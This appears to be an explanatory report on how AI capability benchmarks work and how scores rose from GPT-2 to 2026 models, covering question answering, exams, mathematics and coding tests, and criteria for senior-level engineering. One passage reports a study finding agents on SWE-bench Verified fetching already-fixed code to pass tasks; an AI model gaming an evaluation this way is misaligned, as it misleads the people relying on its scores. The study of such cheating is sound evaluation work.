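# Seven years of progress in AI capability, from question answering to senior-engineer-level software work

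## What is being measured, and what senior-level work means

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do, and researchers estimate it by giving the system tasks and scoring the results. This report covers language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, starting in February 2019, when the company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue an English text coherently for about a paragraph. Tests then consisted mostly of short questions. By December 2026 the leading models were working on software projects for hours or days at a time, and researchers were testing them on fixing bugs in real programs, building whole applications and completing paid freelance jobs.

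Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, now says its best model has engineering judgement, which employers look for in senior engineers. To assess that claim, a reader needs to know how the tests work and to have a definition of "senior" that does not come from a company selling models.

### From a model's output to a score

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text. Its basic task during training is to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. To write an answer, the model gives every possible next fragment a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nobody writes the rules of algebra or of the Python programming language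 into the model, so its developers have to test it to find out what it has learned.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic's engineers, a task has a defined input and a criterion for success, each attempt at it is a trial, and a grader checks the result. A grader for multiple-choice questions only has to compare the model's letter with the answer key, while one for programming tasks usually runs the code. In one of the guide's examples, the task is to fix a fault that lets people log in with an empty password. The grader tries an empty password and then a missing one, and the fix passes only if the program rejects both. The benchmark score is normally the share of tasks passed, often averaged over several trials because the same model can answer the same question differently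 each time.

That variation matters when reading a score. A model that succeeds at a task three times in four has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

Automatic graders are cheap and consistent, but they check only what their designers thought of. A repair could pass both password tests and still be code that no colleague would want to maintain. Evaluators can also have a second model mark the code against written standards, or ask human experts to judge it, and Anthropic recommends combining methods. However, the second model's marks need checking against human ones, and the experts are slow and expensive.

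A model's score also needs to be compared with something, such as a human baseline, which is the measured score or completion time of people given the same tasks. By 2018, language models had beaten the human score on a reading-comprehension benchmark, although Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that they were still useless for most tasks. Beating a baseline shows only how a model did on those tasks under those conditions, and the reading test covered very little of what ordinary work involves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human completion times as its baseline to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

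### Models that answer and models that act

The early benchmarks tested a model on a single reply to a prompt. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. To fix a bug in a program, for example, the model writes a command to open a file. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model then writes an edit, runs the program's tests, reads the error message and tries something else. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or cost.

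When a model works as an agent, a grader can check what it did as well as what it said. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader can check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. An early mistake can ruin all the later work that depends on it, but an agent, unlike a model that answers only once, has a chance to notice the error message.

The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and manages the loop in which it works. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the computations in published research. The same model scored 95% after Anthropic corrected faults in the test and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. Part of the gain came from correcting the grader, which had been rejecting "96.12" because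 it expected "96.124991…". The two scores do not show how much came from the scaffold.

### Why a score goes out of date

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, reached this point in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored a reported 98%. Even before saturation, only the hardest tasks remain unsolved, so a large improvement in a model may add only a point or two to its score. A test's format can also hide improvement. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests had the model answer once, and the gains were on longer tasks.

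When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one, and a score of 40% on the new benchmark has no fixed relation to 90% on the old one. Second Thoughts describes the result as a series of short lines with no long-term trend to draw through them. This makes it hard to compare AI capability in 2019 and 2026.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because developers train models on text from the internet, where researchers publish benchmarks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, reports that some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% when researchers tested them on new problems written to match an existing mathematics benchmark. Precautions can also fail. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, put a unique marker string in its files so that developers could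 keep them out of training data. GPT-4 had memorised the string, and OpenAI left BIG-bench out of the model's published results, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026).

Outsiders often cannot check whether a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to measure it. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites a review of 30 prominent models in October 2024, which found that only nine came with any information about such overlap.

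Agents can also look up answers during a test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the logs of tests run by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported faults in real software, they found agents fetching later versions of the code, in which the fault was already fixed. Agents succeeded this way in only 0.1% of the logs. The figure is a lower bound, but it gives no reason to think that looking up answers explains the scores on that benchmark.

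### The models that mark the period

These are the main models from 2019 to 2026, by date of first announcement or release:

- February 2019: GPT-2, from OpenAI.
- May 2020: GPT-3, a much larger successor that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.
- July 2021: Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 with further training on public program code.
- March 2023: GPT-4.
- September 2024: o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.
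- August 2025: GPT-5.
- February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic.
- April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic opened to selected organisations only.
- November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2.
- Late 2026, shortly after Fable 5.2: GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). The first version for general use, Fable 5, came out on June 9, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this was less than three months after Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

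The gaps between entries have shrunk from a year or more to weeks. GPT-6 Astra dates from September 3, 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* already compares that model's successor with Fable 5.2. A benchmark result from the start of 2026 describes a model that its maker has since replaced several times.

### What employers mean by "senior"

Software companies sort their engineers into levels, and some publish the descriptions, which they call career ladders. The table condenses the first three levels at Dropbox, the file-storage company. The entry level comes from Dropbox's *IC1 Software Engineer*, and the next two come from its *IC2 Software Development Engineer in Test* and *IC3 Software Development Engineer in Test*. The last two pages are for engineers who build testing tools, but Dropbox's *IC3 Data Engineer* defines the scope of the third level in the same terms. The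 column headings are the usual industry names, matched to Dropbox's numbered levels by content.

| | Junior | Mid-level | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of task | Defined tasks | Defined projects | Projects with several milestones, serving the team's quarterly goals |
| Clarity of the request | Problem has a defined solution | Problem defined, solution open | Problem ambiguous and open-ended |
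| Independence | Specific guidance; goes to the manager when stuck | High-level guidance | Finds the right solution alone, consulting where needed |
| Code quality | No glaring errors; remaining bugs in edge cases or design | Durable software, from design to release | Simple, maintainable design |
| Others' work | Joins code reviews, partly to learn | May do some mentoring | Keeps up quality in code reviews, mentors, may lead a project |

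Dropbox sums up its entry level as delivering "lots of high quality production-ready code with direction from the team". At higher levels, the main difference is that engineers start with fewer decisions already made for them and are responsible for more of what happens afterwards. A very difficult benchmark task can still resemble junior work in this respect if its author has already decided exactly what the program must do.

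Two other companies describe senior engineers in much the same way. At GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, a senior engineer can deliver work from unclear requirements, take on large, vaguely described issues, and coach others. GitLab's *Engineering Career Framework* also requires everything expected of the level below. Redgate makes database software, and its *Senior Software Engineer* describes someone who leads large, complex projects and adds mentoring and technical influence to the mid-level role.

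The boundary is less settled than the table suggests. *The Software Engineer's Career Ladder*, an engineer's blog post, assigns vaguely defined features to mid-level engineers, while senior engineers start from a known problem and have to work out how to solve it. By that definition, handling a vague request is not enough to make an engineer senior. Both the table and the post leave some work to higher levels. In the post, "staff" engineers decide which problems are worth solving, so a model need not do that to count as senior.

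### Five criteria

Companies write ladders for people, and much of what is in them (interviewing candidates, taking part in office life) has no bearing on whether a model can do the engineering. A ladder also takes for granted that certain abilities arrive together. Someone who can design a large system can presumably handle a small repair, and an employer has no need to test for it. With a model that is an open question, and each ability needs its own evidence. Five criteria cover the engineering part:

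1. Size. The model completes projects that would take a skilled person weeks. It fails this if its success rate collapses once tasks go beyond a few hours or a day.
2. Unclear requests. Given a vague description, it works out what the person needs, asks when the answer would change the result, and picks a sensible design. Success only on tasks with a full specification would leave this unproven.
3. Independence. It gets to the end with little supervision, and recognises when it should stop and consult someone. If an engineer has to check and redirect it every few steps, the engineer is supplying the seniority.
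4. Quality. The people who maintain the software would accept the code and be content to live with it. Passing the tests is necessary for this and falls well short of it.
5. Responsibility over time. The work holds up months later, and the model finds and corrects mistakes, both its own and those in code that others have written.

The fifth criterion needs some adapting to apply to a model. Dropbox's *what is impact* makes senior staff more directly accountable for the consequences of their decisions. Nobody can hold a model accountable in that sense, but an observer can check whether its decisions turn out well. The same page says an engineer should deliver repeatedly and sustainably, which applies to all five criteria and means that one impressive project would not earn a person the title.

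No single benchmark was built to test all five criteria, partly because a good benchmark needs clear tasks and consistent scoring. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any result, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Following this advice makes scoring fairer, but it also removes most of the ambiguity that the second criterion is about. HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, was designed the same way. Second Thoughts quotes its designers as saying that the instructions are meant to be unambiguous and that no task involves dealing with other people.

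Other benchmarks try to measure one of the missing criteria. FrontierCode 2.0 scores code by whether the maintainers of an open-source project would accept it, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表* (2026). This is close to the fourth criterion but does not address the fifth. More generally, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that such tests cannot serve every purpose of evaluation.

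The criteria also help in judging evidence from outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, describes a model that takes on large, loosely defined problems with "strong architectural judgment", wording close to that of the ladders. The company's main example, as NDTV Profit quotes it, is a team of agents that rewrote an important live service in another programming language, Rust, after which it started about 26 times faster. Although this is a single case chosen by the seller, it is real evidence on size, and probably on independence. It is much weaker evidence on unclear requests, because the old service already showed in detail what the new one had to do.

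## Answering questions: from GPT-2 to expert examinations

Before GPT-2, researchers usually built a question-answering system by training it on thousands of examples from the same test it would later take. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) skipped that step in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They trained GPT-2 only to predict text, using about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and then tried it on standard language tests. Web pages contain questions followed by answers, and sentences followed by translations, so the researchers guessed that a large enough model would learn these tasks because doing so helps it predict what comes next.

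### Reading a passage and recalling a fact

CoQA is a reading test in the form of a conversation about a passage, and some of its questions, such as "Why?", make sense only in light of earlier ones. Researchers gave GPT-2 the passage and the conversation so far, and took whatever it wrote next as its answer. It scored 55 on the F1 measure. People scored 89, and the best system trained on CoQA's examples was already close to that. A system trained this way passed the human score later in 2019.

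F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that also appear in the reference answer, and recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's words that the model used. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), usually multiplied by 100. Suppose the question is where somebody found her keys, and the reference answer is "kitchen drawer". The answer "bottom kitchen drawer under some towels" contains both reference words (R = 1) among its six words (P = 1/3), so it gets an F1 of 50. The wrong answer "kitchen table" also gets 50, because one of its two words matches one of the two reference words (P = R = 1/2).

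So a score of 55 does not mean GPT-2 answered 55% of the questions correctly. When Radford and colleagues read its answers, they found it often relied on crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

GPT-2 did much worse without a passage to read. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, it had to answer from what it had retained in training. It got 4.1% right under exact-match scoring, which gives no partial credit, while systems that could search through documents got 30 to 50%. The human baseline, reported in a footnote, came from Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia. He answered 14 of 100 questions correctly and counted three more that he felt he should have known. GPT-2 did have some knowledge, since it was right 63% of the time on the 1% of questions where it was most confident. But it was also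 fairly confident in some wrong answers, such as that California is the largest US state by area. The smallest model in the study scored under 1%, which suggested that a model bigger than GPT-2 would do better, but the researchers judged GPT-2 "far from use-able" in practice.

### Passing people on one kind of question

Systems trained for a particular test were well ahead of GPT-2 at this point. They included the reading-comprehension systems that, as Second Thoughts noted, had outperformed people by 2018 but were little use for anything else. Their design explains much of the gap. In SQuAD, the best-known test of this kind, every answer is a run of words copied from the passage, so a system only had to output the positions where the answer starts and ends. It could not write a sentence of its own or follow a request.

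The skill was fragile even within the task. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a distracting sentence to each SQuAD passage, worded so as not to mislead a human reader. The average F1 of sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36. These systems were slightly older than the ones that outscored people, but the drop shows how a program could score well by matching words in the question to words nearby in the text.

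SuperGLUE, which Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues published in 2019, was meant to be a broader test. It averages scores on eight tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, picking the more likely cause of an event, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The human baseline, which comes partly from crowd workers with brief training, is 89.8. The strongest system at launch scored about 71. In January 2021, less than two years later, systems from Microsoft and Google both scored just over 90.

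Those systems had also trained on examples of each task, and they mostly chose among a few options. A program could beat the human average on SuperGLUE and still be unable to draft an email. Radford and colleagues had already described systems of this type as "narrow experts", and SuperGLUE's eight tasks broadened them only a little.

### Examples in the prompt

GPT-3 scored lower than the specialised systems on SuperGLUE, but it was the more important development. It had 175 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it by few-shot prompting, which puts some solved examples in the prompt before the new question. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Radford and colleagues had prompted GPT-2 this way for translation and Natural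 Questions, but the technique worked much better with the larger model.

On TriviaQA, a set of questions written by trivia enthusiasts, GPT-3 answered 64% correctly with no examples, 68% with one and 71% with a few dozen. When TriviaQA came out in 2017, the best program scored about 40% and people about 80%, both with documents to consult. GPT-3 had no documents, so comparing its scores with the human figure favors people. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 answered 30% correctly, up from GPT-2's 4.1% fifteen months earlier.

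GPT-3 scored about 72 on SuperGLUE, roughly where specialised systems had started, and did no better than chance on the word-meaning task. However, one model had produced all of these results, and it needed only a new prompt to switch tasks, while the older systems needed another round of training. GPT-3 therefore looked like the start of a general tool, unlike a specialised system that scored 90 on SuperGLUE.

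Frontier developers have largely stopped using these early tests. Google's PaLM 2 was already scoring 86% on TriviaQA by 2023. OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, omits CoQA, Natural Questions, SuperGLUE and TriviaQA, so it has no scores to compare with the earlier ones on those tests.

### School and professional examinations

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a wider test for models that could attempt any subject. The benchmark, known as MMLU, has almost 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. GPT-3 scored about 44% and crowd workers about 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers estimated expert performance at about 90% by combining strong candidates' results in different subjects. No individual is expert in all 57, so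 a score of 90% is closer to the performance of a group of specialists than to that of one person.

GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU in March 2023, and by 2024 the best models scored about 90%. That left little room for improvement, because some of the questions are flawed. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of them contain errors, so even a model with perfect knowledge would lose points. MMLU is also missing from OpenAI's 2026 table. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 10%. But the testing company Artificial Analysis has already removed MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its index of model intelligence, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*.

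Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, developers also began training models to follow instructions. A model trained only on web text may continue a question with more questions, because web pages often do. Developers first show the model requests paired with good responses. People then rank several of the model's own responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer.

OpenAI has published responses from several generations of its models to the same requests, including one for a limerick about a dog. GPT-2 produced unrhymed lines that end with squirrels wanting human skin to lick. A 2021 model wrote a clumsy but recognisable limerick about a dog named Rex, and GPT-4's version scans reasonably well. OpenAI chose the examples, and the later models were better in other ways too, so the examples only illustrate the change.

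Instruction training did a great deal to make language models usable by the public, but it barely changed their exam scores. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after this stage of training on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, and the average rose from 73.7% to 74.0%. A test like MMLU would have shown almost no sign of the improvement in usability.

### Science questions and training to reason

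GPQA, which Rein, Hou and colleagues published in November 2023, is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its writers, who had PhDs or were working towards them, tried to make the answers hard to find by searching. Other experts in the same field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% even with web access. GPT-4 scored 39%.

Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. The expert score of 65% and non-expert score of 34% come from the larger collection, although Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* attributes them to Diamond. Experts should do better on Diamond because it leaves out many of the questions they got wrong. When OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to take it, they scored about 70%.

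OpenAI's o1 passed that figure in September 2024 with a score in the high seventies. It was the first prominent model trained extensively to reason using reinforcement learning. The model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before its final answer. If a checker finds the answer correct, the training algorithm makes similar steps more likely in future. After many problems, the model tends to break questions into parts, check its work and abandon approaches that are failing. The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, and mathematics and programming have many such problems.

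Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that every major general-purpose model had this kind of training by late 2025. They report that the leading models scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, and they attribute that year's gains largely to better methods rather than larger training runs.

The benchmark reached saturation in the first half of 2026. R&D World (2026) reports a score of 94.1% for Claude Mythos 5 and says that Anthropic considers the test saturated and plans to stop reporting it. In OpenAI's September table, GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 96.0%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 93.7%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the gap between these two models is between four and five answers.

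Safeguards can now affect a score like this more than knowledge does. Claude Fable 5 refuses many scientific questions that might help someone misuse biology or chemistry, and Anthropic offers an option that passes refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With that option on, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond in tests by the company Vals AI. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Nearly 38 points of the higher score came from the older model's answers.

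### Questions that earlier models failed

The data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built a harder examination, Humanity's Last Exam, because MMLU and GPQA were no longer strong signals of progress, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*. The exam came out in January 2025 and has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short answer that a grader can compare with the official one. One question asks for the maternal great-grandfather of Jason in Greek mythology, and another asks for the forces on a sliding block attached to a rod. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The best model at launch, o1, scored 8.3%.

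The 8.3% score was low by design, because the organisers ran each submission past leading models and automatically rejected any that the models could answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to human reviewers. The models of the time therefore answered roughly four in five of the questions that specialists tried on them, while the same generation of models scored in single figures on a selection from the remainder. Neither figure is a good estimate of what the models knew, since contributors could submit easy questions, which raised the first figure, and the filter removed them, which lowered the second.

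The filter also guarantees that scores will rise somewhat later, even if models stay the same. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It gets about 100 right and the organisers delete those, which leaves it with a score of zero on the remaining 900. If it takes those 900 again, it will get about 90 right, and its score will rise from 0 to 10%. Scale AI itself warned that small differences between models at launch meant little.

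Questions with a wrong official answer also pass the filter easily, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 1,000 of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all of them passed, their share would rise from 1.4% of the attempts to 7.7% of the 13,000 survivors. Expert review should then catch many of them, but apparently not all. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, estimated that published research conflicted with the official answer on about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. If that is roughly right, a well-informed model could not score close to 100%, at least in those subjects.

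None of this can explain most of the rise since. Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models reached about 25% during 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4% in February 2026. The exam's makers had thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early. Mythos 5 later scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result in Artificial Analysis' independent tests, at 61.4%. OpenAI's September table lists Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with tools, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%.

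Humanity's Last Exam is thus the only examination in this series that leading models have not saturated. Mythos 5 scored 94% on GPQA Diamond and 59% on Humanity's Last Exam, but much of the difference comes from how the questions were chosen, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that the subject matter is beyond the model. Putting such scores on one scale takes statistical methods. According to Scale AI, a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed scientific questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could carry out research.

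### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is harder and much less open to lucky guesses. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, and such problems take experts hours or days. Tier 4 is the hardest part. There is no human percentage score for comparison, although the problems have known solutions. Models may run code and search the web, which Epoch considers fair because the problems are not public and mathematicians look up papers too.

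When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the leading models could solve only a handful of its problems. GPT-5 Pro then solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of that model that solved six problems each and eight different problems between them. On a test this small, luck can change a score by several percentage points.

GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch released a revised version in June 2026 with 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public. On it, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Because the 38% and 75% scores come from different versions, some of the increase may come from the change of problems. In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds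 to 40 of the 41 private problems.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, which raises the suspicion that its models were trained on the answers. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 problems. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. With so few problems the difference may be chance, but training on the answers would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see. Fable 5, which scored 88%, was made by a competitor without that access.

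Epoch now also uses the FrontierMath name for a second collection of research questions that nobody had solved when Epoch chose them. Graders have no known answer to compare with a model's, so Epoch relies on specialist mathematicians and on programs written to check answers to individual problems.

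## Writing single functions and solving contest problems

Graders now usually check a model's code by running it. Until about 2021, researchers mostly scored it by how closely its text matched a reference solution, often using BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts the short runs of words two texts share.

Matching text against a reference works even worse for code than F1 does for answers about a passage. If the task is to add 1 to every number in a list, a program that adds 2 differs from the reference solution by a single character, so it gets a nearly perfect match. A correct program written in another style may share very little text with the reference. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that wrong programs written by a model often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. They used unit tests instead, which run the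 program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones.

### HumanEval and Codex

The paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model also introduced a benchmark for it, HumanEval, which has 164 Python problems. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on code from the website GitHub, where people had already posted solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description in English, usually with an example or two. The model writes the rest of the function, and the grader runs an average of 7.7 tests on it.

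One of the easiest problems asks for a function called `incr_list` that adds 1 to each number in a list. The prompt shows that `[1, 2, 3]` should become `[2, 3, 4]`, and `return [i + 1 for i in l]` is a correct answer. Codex got this right in 90% of its attempts, compared with 17% for a problem about adding up the odd numbers in even positions and 0.5% for one that asks for a function to undo a simple scrambling of letters.

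Codex solved 28.8% of the benchmark's problems on one attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, a public model whose training text was about 8% code, solved 11.4%, so exposure to code probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues expected that a strong student finishing an introductory programming course would still beat Codex. They also gave it descriptions that chained simple steps, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each extra step cut the success rate by a factor of two or three, whereas a person who can program two such steps can normally program ten.

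### One attempt or a hundred

Codex solved about 70% of HumanEval problems when given 100 attempts at each. This is its pass@100 score, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all the tests.

To estimate it, researchers generate n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain only failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. With 10 programs of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

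A simpler method would take the 30% success rate and calculate 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83%. Chen and colleagues rejected this method because its estimates are too low on average.

A model can have a high pass@100 and a low pass@1 because the two measure different abilities. Pass@1 is how often a single attempt produces working code, while pass@100 is how often at least one of 100 attempts does. A high pass@100 is useful only if someone can identify the working program. A model that solves the unscrambling problem in 0.5% of attempts has about a 39% chance of producing at least one correct program in 100 tries, but a user without tests would have to find it among about 99 wrong ones.

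Chen and colleagues measured how much the method of choosing among a model's programs matters, using a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems on one attempt, and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of 100 programs. When they instead picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%, so most of the benefit of the extra attempts was lost.

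### Wrong programs that passed, and problems seen before

By 2023 GPT-4 was passing the tests for 88.4% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, but some of those programs were wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a ChatGPT program that was supposed to return the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The program still passed because its outputs for HumanEval's test inputs happened to be in order.

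Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to catch such errors. ChatGPT wrote about 30 test inputs for each problem, and a program then made many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list. EvalPlus ran the model's code and a correct solution on every input and compared the outputs. This raised the average number of tests per problem from fewer than 10 to 764. GPT-4's score fell to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its passing programs failed the larger set. ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%, and two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests now scored higher.

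The researchers also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because its code was missing brackets.

Adding tests doesn't make a score more reliable if the problems were in the model's training data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded the date of each, so that evaluators can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. On LeetCode problems, a DeepSeek model scored sharply lower on those published from September 2023, the month of its release, and GPT-4o scored lower on those published from November 2023, just after its stated training cutoff. Contamination is a more likely explanation than harder contests, which would probably have lowered both models' scores from the same month.

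The same study compared models' results on LiveCodeBench and HumanEval. Some models did well on both, while others, mainly open models with additional training for particular tasks, did well only on HumanEval. Their HumanEval scores poorly predicted how they would do on new problems.

LiveCodeBench left out the hardest contest problems because models of the time could solve almost none of them. A later version, LiveCodeBench Pro, includes olympiad-level problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, solves 84% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro with one attempt at each.

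### Contest problems and AlphaCode

Unlike most HumanEval problems, contest problems specify what the program must achieve but not how. In Backspace, a medium-difficulty problem, the program is given two strings of letters and must decide whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing the backspace key in place of some of the letters. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb". Trying every combination of key presses would take far too long, since the strings can have 100,000 letters and the program has two seconds. The solver has to notice that the problem is easy if the program compares the strings from the end and skips two letters of the first string whenever the letters differ.

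Early language models solved almost none of these problems. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, a set of 10,000 problems collected from public websites at introductory, interview and competition level. The best model tested, GPT-Neo, solved 1.1% of the test problems. GPT-2, after further training on code, solved 0.7%. None of the models solved any competition problems.

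Even these low scores were slightly too high. Some APPS problems have only two tests and expect "YES" or "NO", so a wrong program can pass by luck. When the researchers checked 12 such passes by hand, 8 were wrong. Later systems built on GPT-4 reached around 60 to 70% on APPS, according to the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), although one that solved 71% of introductory problems solved only 23% of competition-level ones.

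DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to perform roughly as well as a typical human entrant in programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how it generated a huge number of programs for each problem, up to a million in some experiments, and tested them on the few example inputs and outputs supplied with the problem. This eliminated about 99% of them. AlphaCode then ran the remaining programs on new inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, because correct programs would end up in the same group and incorrect ones would be scattered across many.

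The researchers tested AlphaCode by simulating its entry in ten recent contests, each with more than 5,000 participants, on Codeforces, a website that holds regular programming competitions. With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode finished behind 54.3% of entrants on average, slightly below the middle. Without that limit it finished behind 48.8%, but needed an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved. The simulation assumed 7,500 of Google's AI chips running for the whole contest. On a separate set of problems, generating a thousand times as many programs, a million per problem instead of 1,000, raised the share solved from 21% to 34%.

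### Reasoning models on Codeforces

Codeforces gives contestants ratings similar to those in chess. If two contestants have ratings A and B, the probability that the one rated A finishes higher is 1/(1 + 10^((B−A)/400)). GPT-4 had a rating of 392, in the bottom 5%. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives estimates for the models that followed, based on simulated contests held after their training data ended:

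| Model | Estimated rating | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training and a hand-designed selection method | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, the successor to o1 | 2724 | 99.8th |

By the formula, o3 would finish above o1-ioi in about 95% of contests. The very best human competitors were still well ahead of it.

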